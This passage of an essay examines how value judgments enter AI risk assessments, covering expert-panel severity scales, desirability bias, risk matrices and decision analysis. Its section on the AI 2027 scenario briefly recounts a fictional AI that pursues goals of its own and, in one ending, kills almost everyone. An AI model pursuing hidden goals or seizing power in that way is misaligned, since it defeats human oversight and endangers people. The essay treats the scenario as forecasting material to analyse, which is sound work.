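Gregor Betz offered a different defence of the value-free ideal in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge their claims until almost no risk of error remains, for example by stating that an outcome is possible or that its probability lies within a wide range. They then don't need to weigh the consequences of a mistake, because the hedged claims are beyond reasonable doubt. But they still have to decide how far to hedge. A range of 0.1% to 60% is more likely to be correct than one of 5% to 20%, but it may be useless to a regulator, and choosing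 between them means weighing the harm of being wrong against the harm of being unhelpful. An analyst could publish both ranges, which would reduce the problem but not quite remove it.

Horizon scans consist largely of hedged claims, which Betz would approve of. Someone who writes that self-rewriting malware *could* evade current defences runs little risk of error. Values enter when the scanners decide which possibilities to include. If checking a signal costs £500 and catching a real one is worth £50,000, any signal with more than a 1% chance of being real is worth checking. If catching one is worth only £5,000, the cut-off rises to 10%. Scanners who agree on how likely each signal is to be real can therefore still produce lists of very different lengths, because they place different values on catching a real one.

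### What a panel's percentage takes for granted

The second premise holds for an expert panel, since its members may be wrong, but the first does not hold for the panel's headline figure. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a probability of about one in five for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, and nobody had to accept that the catastrophe would or would not happen. Jeffrey's reply therefore works well for an individual expert answering a fixed question, who should give an honest probability regardless of which mistake would be worse.

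Building caution into a forecast leads to double counting. Suppose a cautious regulator sets a low threshold, requiring tests for any risk above 5%. An expert who believes the risk is 3% but reports 6% to be on the safe side triggers the requirement. The expert and the regulator have each added a safety margin without knowing about the other's.

Panel organisers, however, do accept and reject hypotheses. Saeri and colleagues had to decide which ratings of vulnerability and responsibility to call "consensus". Their main text requires more than 60% of answers to fall exactly on the median, but their supplement gives the figure as more than 50%, so an item with 55% would count as consensus only under the supplement's rule. A lenient rule may hide a serious minority view, while a strict one may make a settled matter look open and give officials an excuse to wait. The choice depends partly on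 which error would be worse, as Rudner argued.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

Values have a much larger effect on the questions. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used covers ten kinds of harm and has five levels. Here are the top three levels for three of those harms.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
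| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Dividing the dollar figure in a row by its human toll gives a rough price for a life. The bottom of the catastrophic level pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The price is $10,000 per death at the top of the severe level and about $1 million per casualty at the top of the substantial level. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, $100 billion would be equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

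Saeri and colleagues did not propose these equivalences, and they warn that the entries within a level may not be equally severe. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. But when a panellist assigns ten points to "catastrophic", a reader can't tell which column the panellist had in mind.

The financial threshold for a catastrophe also changed, from $10 billion in the draft survey to $100 billion in the final version. Six experts tried out the draft while thinking aloud, and participants objected that $10 billion was too low compared with the other levels. Saeri and colleagues also noted that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The first reason is a value judgment about how money compares with other harms. The second is practical, since a threshold that some risks already cross every year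 does little to distinguish one risk from another. After the change, a $50 billion loss did not fall into any level.

One panellist thought that, even with mitigations, losses from AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. A single year of such losses would have counted as catastrophic under the draft scale, but under the final scale they do so only if the panellist adds up five years of losses.

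Some invented beliefs show how far a scale can change a ranking. Assume that the outcomes in each row never occur together.

| Risk | More than 1 million deaths | Loss of $100 billion–$1 trillion | Loss above $1 trillion | Authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Job losses | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The same forecasts can rank risks differently depending on what counts as a catastrophe and how bad each catastrophe is judged to be. If catastrophe starts at $100 billion, job losses rank first at 12%, followed by weapons at 9% and power centralisation at 7%. If it starts at $1 trillion, weapons rank first at 7%, followed by power centralisation at 6% and job losses at 3%. If the threshold stays at $100 billion but lock-in counts as 100 times worse than the other catastrophes, power centralisation ranks first by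 a wide margin.

Saeri and colleagues also calculated a mean severity for each risk by numbering the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. An expert who is certain of substantial harm scores 3, and so does one who sees even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm. In the published results, competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, ties for the highest mean severity, at 3.49, but ranks only fourth by probability of catastrophe among the five risks with the highest mean severity.

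A scale can also leave out classes of victim. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten columns covered it. The researchers told panellists to adapt the column on human rights, and many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and caution against taking its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals.

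Asking for a separate probability for every kind of harm would avoid most of these problems, but it would make an already long survey ten times longer. A simpler improvement would be to ask each panellist which kind of harm contributed most to their "catastrophic" points. Readers who value lives, money or democracy differently could then at least see which results to distrust.

### Does wanting an outcome make it seem more likely?

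Hopes and fears may also distort an expert's answer after the question is fixed. Psychologists have often tested this with a deck of cards. Participants learn what share of the cards are marked, and that drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, whatever they predict. They then predict whether the next card will be marked.

In 2007 Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed more than five decades of experiments on desirability bias. In the card studies, people predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money. When experimenters asked for a probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the evidence of bias was much weaker. Windschitl, Krizan and two colleagues found a similar pattern in new experiments in 2010, and suggested that people lean towards the outcome they want mainly when they have to guess. These findings modestly support asking experts for percentages.

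Unlike a deck of cards, though, the future of AI has no known odds, and evidence from settings with unknown odds is more worrying. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor reported in 2011 that American football fans stayed too optimistic about their favourite teams throughout a season, even though they saw results every week and were paid for accuracy. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Ben Tappin and colleagues gave people polling evidence that favoured one candidate or the other. People revised their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, even if they had expected the other to win.

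Fear can have the opposite effect. In experiments that Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn published in 2009, people gave an event a higher probability when its consequences were more severe, even with the same evidence about its frequency. The effect seemed to depend on whether anyone could do something about the event. The researchers' explanation was that underestimating a controllable danger does more harm than overestimating it. If so, people were adding a safety margin to the probability, which Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave to others.

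None of these experiments tested AI experts, and most evidence about AI forecasts is correlational. If employees of AI companies give lower probabilities of catastrophe than other people do, hope or self-interest may have biased them. But people who already thought AI was safe may have been more willing to take the jobs, or employees may know something that outsiders do not. Similarly, safety researchers who give high probabilities may be biased by fear or self-interest, may have chosen the field because they already thought AI was dangerous, or may know something that others do not.

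The Delphi study can't settle this because only nine of its panellists reported working for a frontier AI company. About 31% of the whole panel rated weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests that roughly three of the nine did.

The evidence about speed is better than the evidence about harm. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, compares estimates of how much AI speeds up programming. Anthropic employees estimated an average speedup of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026, while a study by METR found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. The forecasters think the employees probably overestimated. Yet METR believed its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may also have had better models than METR's participants. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source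 programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, but even a proven overestimate like this need not come from wishful thinking.

Individual forecasters' histories are just as hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two of its members thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI. Eli Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024, which he attributes partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned from their arguments or just been influenced by their mood. The critic SE Gyges, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, suspects that Kokotajlo still takes many assumptions from OpenAI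 despite having left over safety concerns. This suspicion is a reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't show that any are false.

Assessors could look for bias by asking forecasters which outcomes they want before asking what they expect. Once enough short-term questions have answers, assessors could check whether forecasters tend to err in the direction of the outcomes they want. Such a pattern would be much better evidence of bias than the fact that optimists tend to like AI.

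### AI 2027

Forecast, exploration and warning are unusually hard to separate in a story. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then its research. China steals one of its models, and by the end of 2027 AI surpasses humans at every task. After signs that the AI is pursuing goals of its own, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the "slowdown" ending the American AI systems are made safe just in time.

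Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the story is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They add that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that they are emphatically not doing so. Their explanations suggest that the division between prediction and recommendation is more complicated.

| Part of the story | Kind of judgment | What its writers have said about it |
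|---|---|---|
| AI progress to the end of 2026 | Forecast | Largely extends existing trends, so it is better grounded than the rest |
| Superhuman AI in 2027 | Forecast | Close to the most likely year, but earlier than their median dates |
| The AI's exact goals | Exploration | One specific guess, with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% |
| The slowdown ending | Exploration of a chosen outcome | Added to show a more hopeful way for things to end |
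| The race ending | Forecast that doubles as a warning | The likelier ending in their view, which they hope does not happen |

Lifland, one of the writers, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, why a realistic story needs unlikely events. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest development will never include it. Over two years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

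1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

The writers tried to make the scenario's overall course plausible while accepting that many details would be wrong. This is a sensible approach, but a reader cannot tell from the story alone which sentences are forecasts and which were included to make it suitably strange.

For the slowdown ending, the writers instead started from a good outcome and looked for a path to it. Lifland told AXRP that they had trouble finding a realistic version in which success did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months. He accepted the interviewer's description of the ending as mostly a forecast of what governments would do, with some "wishcasting" about the technical problem. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long worried about AI catastrophe, goes further and describes the ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

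Lifland also said that a scenario reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real. Wanting to alarm people can affect which part of a forecast they remember, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The title gave the most likely year, or mode, and many readers took it for a confident prediction. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 44% later or never. The most likely year would then be 2027 and the median 2030, but AGI would have an 80% chance of not arriving in 2027.

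When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made the revision look larger than it was by comparing its old mode with its new median. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates, with Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

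The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. It also records misses, such as the prediction that China would have begun merging its AI projects by mid-2026. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because three methods of forecasting automated programming gave him almost the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but disclose that Lifland did in one case.

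The same update corrects a more basic confusion. Some forecasters had assumed that no government would slow AI down, while the group's published material implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays. All the group's forecasts are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible.

The AI Futures Project has moved its recommendations to another document, *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group labels it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The label is helpful, but the scenario still contains predictions. The 2030 date is a conditional forecast, and the group's view that the plan is plausible enough to aim for is also a claim about the world. A reader could share the group's wish for a delay and still think the two governments would never agree to one.

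### What to remove and what to declare

Assessors can reasonably try to remove values from an expert's answer to a fixed question. The expert should not raise a probability to be cautious or lower it to protect an employer, and training, scoring and anonymity may all help prevent this. Writing the question, however, requires value judgments about which harms count, how they compare, and how many false alarms to tolerate. Assessors cannot remove these judgments, so they have to keep them separate by declaring them.

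A declaration alone may not achieve much. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't have to, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

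Showing what would change under different values is more useful. Saeri and colleagues disclose how sensitive their 10% line is to the severity scale. If they had also recorded which kind of harm each panellist had in mind, readers could have estimated how far each risk would move. The AI Futures Project could likewise report both the mode and the median wherever it gives a date.

People can make value judgments without noticing. A specialist reading ambiguous computer logs, for example, may not realize that a fear of missing an attack is affecting the result. In such cases, assessors can ask people with different stakes to read the same logs separately, and publish both readings if they disagree.

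## The arguments for separate and for combined outputs

Assessors who have declared their value judgments still have to decide whether to report them separately from the forecasts and warnings. The case for separate outputs rests on five premises:

1. The three kinds of judgment answer to different tests.
2. Merging them loses information that a decision needs.
3. Readers of a merged assessment mistake one kind of judgment for another.
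4. Separate labels make experts accountable for their forecasts and leave value choices to the people entitled to make them.
5. The cost of separating them is bearable.

If all five claims are true, assessors should report the three kinds of judgment separately. This conclusion is only about reporting, so someone could accept it and still want a combined ranking at the end. Several of the best objections are arguments for adding one.

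### Learning from a bad outcome

A critic can accept that forecasts, warnings and value judgments are tested in different ways and still doubt that this matters. A merged ranking can also be tested, by whether the people who follow it suffer less harm. Patients judge a doctor's advice in much the same way, and few ask for the prognosis and the recommendation separately.

Combined advice can be judged by its results when people follow it often enough for a pattern to show. But suppose a regulator ranks attacks on hospitals above an AI-assisted pandemic, and the pandemic happens. The forecasters may have given the pandemic too low a probability, or the probability may have been right and the outcome unlucky. Or the regulator may have given too little weight to a very large number of deaths. One outcome can't show which explanation is correct, and the regulator has to know to do better next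 time. If the probabilities and weights were recorded separately, someone could check the forecasters' other predictions and ask whether the public still accepts the weights. Separate tests therefore matter most for rare and serious harms, even though forecasts of such harms are the hardest to check.

### Two risks that both score 1.0

Suppose risk A has a probability of 0.20 and a harm weight of 5, while risk B has a probability of 0.01 and a harm weight of 100. Multiplying gives the same score for both:

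A: 0.20 × 5 = 1.0
B: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0

Now suppose that everyone agrees on how bad A would be, but experts dispute its probability. For B, experts agree on the probability, but people disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Weight of 5 | Probability of 0.01 |
| Disputed | Probability, from 0.10 to 0.40 | Weight, from 50 to 200 |
| Range of scores | 0.5 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
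| What could narrow the range | Incident data, tests, better forecasts | Discussion among the people affected, then a decision |

A careful assessor might publish the range around each score, but the two risks would still look identical. A regulator ought to treat them differently. Imagine that it can afford to eliminate only one of them, and that a study could reveal whether A's probability is really 0.10 or 0.40. If the first answer is twice as likely as the second, the average is still 0.20. Without the study, the regulator removes 1.0 units of expected harm whichever risk it chooses. With the study, and taking B's weight as 100, it would choose A if the probability is 0.40 and B otherwise:

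⅓ × 2.0 + ⅔ × 1.0 ≈ 1.33

The study is therefore worth about a third of a unit of harm. More research on how often B occurs would not help settle how much anyone should mind it. The regulator can't tell from two scores of 1.0, with or without ranges, which risk needs more study and which needs debate.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. They add that two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may give different weight to security and innovation.

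Merging does even more damage to exploratory judgments. Suppose a horizon scan turns up risk C, which would also have a weight of 100 but whose probability nobody can estimate. At a probability of 0.0001 it scores 0.01 and comes last, and at 0.1 it scores 10 and comes first. Assessors therefore have to either make up a probability or leave C out of the ranking.

Defenders of a single score reply that every summary loses information, and that a minister with 24 risks to consider can't study 24 sets of estimates. This is a good reason to provide a score but not to remove the figures behind it, since adding probabilities and weights to a table of scores takes only two more columns. The score is also a poor guide to spending. A and B have equal scores, but if £1 million would cut A's probability from 0.20 to 0.18 or B's from 0.010 to 0.005, spending it on B would remove five times as much expected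 harm (0.5 units rather than 0.1).

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and cells that usually run from green to red. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend it to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They follow risk-management standards in dividing an assessment into three stages: identification, to find what could go wrong; analysis, to estimate causes, consequences and likelihood; and evaluation, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. These stages correspond closely to exploratory, predictive and normative judgments. They place the matrix in the evaluation stage, but much of the evaluation is already done once someone has coloured the cells. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, safety specialists generally treat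 green as tolerable and red as intolerable, though the preferred practice is to use the colours as a guide rather than a rule.

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of risk matrices. It shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When severe hazards are rarer than mild ones, following the ratings can be worse than choosing at random.

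A grid with four cells can show how this happens. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. A hazard that is low on both is rated "low", and one that is high on only one is rated "medium". In this example, each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
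| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Among hazards of this kind, every one rated "medium" has a smaller product than every one rated "low". A manager who used the ratings to compare a medium hazard with a low one would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were indeed rarer (correlation −0.81), yet the matrix put the real infections into the right bands. They found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They did confirm that the matrix groups very different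 risks together, since its "low" band covered a thousandfold range. They recommend keeping matrices to inform decisions but not drive them.

Their data also include a real example of two infections with equal scores. HIV had a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, while hepatitis G, a very mild infection, had a severity of 10 and a frequency of one in a hundred. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.1 for both. The researchers assigned the severities by judgment, and someone who thought HIV was 100,000 times worse than hepatitis G, instead of 10,000 times, would give it a score ten times higher.

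Cox's results count mainly against merging coarse categories. An assessor who multiplies actual probabilities by actual weights will never rank a risk with a smaller result above one with a larger result. The matrix also has the advantage that an organisation has to colour the cells before it places any risk on the grid, which makes it harder to decide what is tolerable after seeing which products the answer would affect.

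### How readers understand "could"

In a merged narrative, a single verb is often all that distinguishes a forecast from a warning. Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found in *Can > Will* that statements about what "can" happen tend to describe extreme outcomes, but that people believe those outcomes to be probable. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen report five experiments on products such as cosmetics and drugs, in which people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than benefits that "can" happen. Juanchich and colleagues describe a related problem with "unlikely". The word usually suggests a probability of 10% to 40%, but people also used it for outcomes that were above the range they had seen and had a probability of zero.

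These findings support the claim that readers mistake warnings for forecasts. They also cast doubt on the proposed remedy, because a reader who takes "could" to mean "probably will" may still read it that way under a heading that says "exploratory". It would probably help more to put a sentence beside the warning, such as "we cannot estimate how likely this is" or "we think this has less than a 1% chance of happening".

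The closest experiments on whole formats concern risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Holly Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, 1,426 people from the UK read about flood risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, then answered questions such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The matrices did not always beat the text. Participants did better when the axis labels rose in the same way as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. But both the matrices and the text gave likelihood and impact separately, so the experiments did not test what happens when readers see only a combined result.

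Research on colour is more relevant to that question, because the colour of a cell adds a combined verdict to the separate facts. A leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication reports that people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. If red starts at a probability of 25%, for example, a cut from 26% to 24% may look more valuable than a cut from 24% to 10%. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

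The colour studies give some support to separate reporting, but they also suggest that publishing the components is not enough. Participants followed the colours even though they could see each risk's likelihood and impact. If an assessor adds an overall ranking to the three outputs, people may read only the ranking.

None of these experiments involved AI risks, and there seem to be none in which decision-makers read the same AI risk assessment in separate and combined forms. The claim that separate outputs improve decisions about AI therefore rests on argument and analogy. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving officials the same findings as a ranking, as three labelled outputs, or as both. They could then ask the officials how likely the main harms are, how they would divide a budget, and what new evidence would change their answers.

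### Handing values over

If an expert publishes only a ranking, almost any outcome is compatible with it. If the expert gives a separate probability, outcomes can show that the expert, or at least the panel, was wrong. The case for separate outputs also assumes that experts should leave the weights to somebody else. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, compares a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person with a 15% risk for each of two people. Both mean 0.3 expected cases, but the committee argues that no amount of analysis can tell which is worse, and that scientists should not be expected to make such choices for society.

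Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that nobody can "package" the values in a piece of science and pass them to a policymaker, and that the public cannot send its values to scientists in a similar package. If you ask a specialist in the movement of trucks whether you have time to cross the road, the specialist can answer yes or no only by estimating when the truck will arrive and weighing your being hit against your getting across. Beliefs and values are different, but even the specialist may be unable to say how much each contributed to the answer.

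When there is one number to report and the specialist can measure it, the specialist can say "the truck will arrive in six seconds" and let the pedestrian decide. But a forecast of AI harm may depend on dozens of choices about definitions, data and models, each of which makes some errors more likely than others. Even ten yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of the forecast. No official can work out which version matches the public's values, and the forecasters may not remember making many of the choices.

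Winsberg's argument is a convincing warning against treating a labelled forecast as free of values, but a weaker argument against labels. Most of the ten choices may hardly affect the result, and forecasters can check this by changing them one at a time, then report those that matter. The weight on risk B is also easy to hand over, since it is a single number visible in the calculation. Merging the outputs would not make the hidden values any easier to find. In work with Stephanie Harvard, Winsberg says he would prefer scientists to involve the people affected while still choosing their methods. That would change who takes part in the forecast, but forecasters could still report it separately.

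### Cost and delay

The fifth premise is easy to defend for separate headings, which cost almost nothing, and much harder to defend for separate institutions.

Delay is a more serious worry. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. They warn that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is that fast. An agency that had to finish a forecast, a horizon scan and a public consultation before it acted might act too late.

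The three outputs don't have to appear together. An agency can publish a warning on the day it finds a credible signal, update its forecasts every month, and review its tolerability thresholds every few years. A merged assessment has to wait for its slowest component, so separate outputs could well be faster. They would risk delay if nobody were allowed to act until all three were complete, but an agency can avoid such a rule. It can also do much less work for routine decisions. *Understanding Risk* recommends extensive work only for a small number of novel or highly contested decisions, and standard procedures for most others.

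### Decision analysis

Decision analysts agree that experts should supply the probabilities and other people should supply the values. The analyst then combines the two using an openly stated rule. Usually, for each policy, the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then recommends the policy with the highest total. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues that failing to separate facts from values wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

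In a well-known example from the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and many residents objected. Both sides argued about which bullet was best, a question that mixed facts with values. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, and asked officials and residents how much each factor should count. They combined the two sets of answers and identified a bullet that had more stopping power than the existing one but a lower rating for injury, and the city adopted it.

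The strongest reason to combine outputs is that somebody will combine them anyway. A minister who receives a forecast, a list of warnings and a threshold has to reach one decision, and without a rule will weigh them privately and perhaps inconsistently. A rule makes the weighing visible, and it can reveal a conflict that three separate outputs can't, in which an official accepts the probabilities and the weights but rejects the policy they favour. In that case, either the inputs leave out something the official cares about or the official is making a mistake.

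However, technical settings can contain value judgments that nobody discussed. Suppose the harm from risk B would fall 50 years from now, and the analyst discounts future harm at 3% a year. B's weight of 100 becomes

100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 23

and its score falls from 1.0 to 0.23, well below A's. Whether harm to people in 50 years matters less than harm today is a moral question, but a reader might never notice the line of the spreadsheet that answers it. *Understanding Risk* accepts that such methods can clarify trade-offs, and warns against using them in place of public discussion. It recommends that the parties agree in advance which methods to use and that they can ask for the analysis to be run again on other assumptions.

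Decision analysis also needs a probability for everything it includes. An analyst can supply a personal estimate for risk C, or for "something we haven't thought of", but the result will look as solid as one based on good data. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* warns that this can make decision-makers overconfident and lead them to choose policies that fail when events unfold unexpectedly.

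### Robust decision making

Another method, robust decision making, avoids the problem by starting from the policies. It aims at better decisions instead of better predictions (Lempert 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*). Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the policy. They use this method under "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value them. The disputes over A's probability and B's weight would both qualify.

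Suppose the regulator can spend its whole budget eliminating either risk, or split the budget and eliminate 60% of each. The table shows how much expected harm each policy would remove in four cases. The last row gives each policy's largest regret, which is the most it falls short of the best policy in any one case.

| Case | All on A | All on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability 0.10, B's weight 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
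| A's probability 0.40, B's weight 50 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A's probability 0.10, B's weight 200 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| A's probability 0.40, B's weight 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Largest regret | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Splitting the budget is never far from the best choice. Its maximum regret is the lowest of any option as long as it eliminates more than 20% of each risk. People who disagree about A's probability and B's weight can therefore agree on what to do without settling whether they disagree about facts or values.

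This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks separate outputs must come first. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint that decision-makers learn little from a 20% probability about whether they could change it. But all three kinds of judgment reappear when someone questions the table. Choosing which futures to include is an exploratory judgment, and a policy can look robust only because nobody thought of the future in which it fails. Choosing to minimise the largest regret is a normative judgment, and someone who cared only about the average might choose differently. If every policy fails in some future, the regulator will also want to know how likely those futures are, which is a predictive judgment. Robust decision making can reduce the number of disputes a regulator has to settle, but it works best when analysts label the ones that remain.

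### Getting the right science

*Understanding Risk* argues that an assessment must get the science right and also include "the right science", meaning research on the questions that matter to the decision. This requires the people affected to help choose the questions at the beginning.

Its most striking case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The government spent billions of dollars studying proposed sites, mostly to estimate how much radioactive material might leak. Many technical experts came to think the site could be acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. Opponents asked why the country needed a permanent store so soon, when the nuclear regulator had judged surface storage safe well into the next century. They also asked whether it was fair to send the waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's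 nuclear tests. Even an accurate forecast of leakage, kept separate and properly labelled, would not have answered either question.

The committee proposed an "analytic-deliberative" process, which alternates between research and discussion. In 1992 and 1993, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency brought together the groups affected by a planned limit on chemicals that form when water companies disinfect drinking water. Some of them wanted rules that would allow alternatives to chlorine. Discussing this disagreement about what people wanted led the negotiators to a factual question that the experts had not answered, which was how much risk microbes posed. They knew too little about the untreated water in different regions to estimate it. They agreed on provisional limits, a requirement for large suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limits a few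 years later.

AI assessments can have the same problem. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used had no column for harm to AI systems, and better forecasting could not have made up for that omission.

The argument is strong against finishing the science before consulting anyone, and against institutions that do not talk to each other, but it is weaker against separate outputs. Values can determine which question the experts answer without determining the answer. *Understanding Risk* itself distinguishes deliberation from analysis, which answers factual questions by methods that others can repeat. The evidence that the process works is also limited. The committee acknowledges that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that success had no clear definition, and it accepts that concerns about cost are legitimate.

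### Several answers instead of one

Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, would divide an assessment by point of view. Stirling argues that pressure to give one definitive answer makes scientific advice less accurate and easier to manipulate. Experts should instead give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions and values behind each. For the two risks above, an expert might write:

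A takes priority if its probability is 0.40 and B's weight is 100, but B takes priority if A's probability is 0.20 and B's weight is 200.

Each sentence combines a forecast with a value judgment, but does so openly.

Stirling's main evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. Yet results across the 63 studies differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The answer depended on the assumptions, but someone who read only one study would have seen a clear answer.

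There is less evidence that decision-makers want such advice. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked options for genetically modified crops, and how the rankings changed with the way each adviser framed the question. Several civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This suggests that officials may underestimate what a minister can handle, though it is only one minister's reaction, reported by one of the researchers.

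Separate outputs show what people disagree about, and conditional advice shows whether the disagreement affects the decision. An expert needs separate probabilities and weights to write conditional advice. But five disputed inputs with two possible values each give 32 combinations, so someone has to choose which to print, and should probably start with those that change the recommendation.

### Selective readers and misleading labels

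A report with several parts also makes it easier for readers to choose the part that suits them. An AI company can quote the low probability, a campaign group can quote the most frightening possibility, and a minister can quote whichever threshold the product meets. Stirling admits that plural advice is not immune to political pressure and claims only that it makes the pressure easier to see. Merging the parts doesn't prevent selective quotation either, because a lobbyist with 63 studies to choose from can pick a whole study.

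Assessors can make each output harder to quote on its own by mentioning the others in it. "We estimate a 3% probability, and have not judged whether 3% is acceptable" is harder to misuse than "the probability is only 3%". A government could also require officials to respond in writing to the forecast, the warnings and the value judgments before they decide. Officials could still disregard a warning, but there would be a written record that they did.

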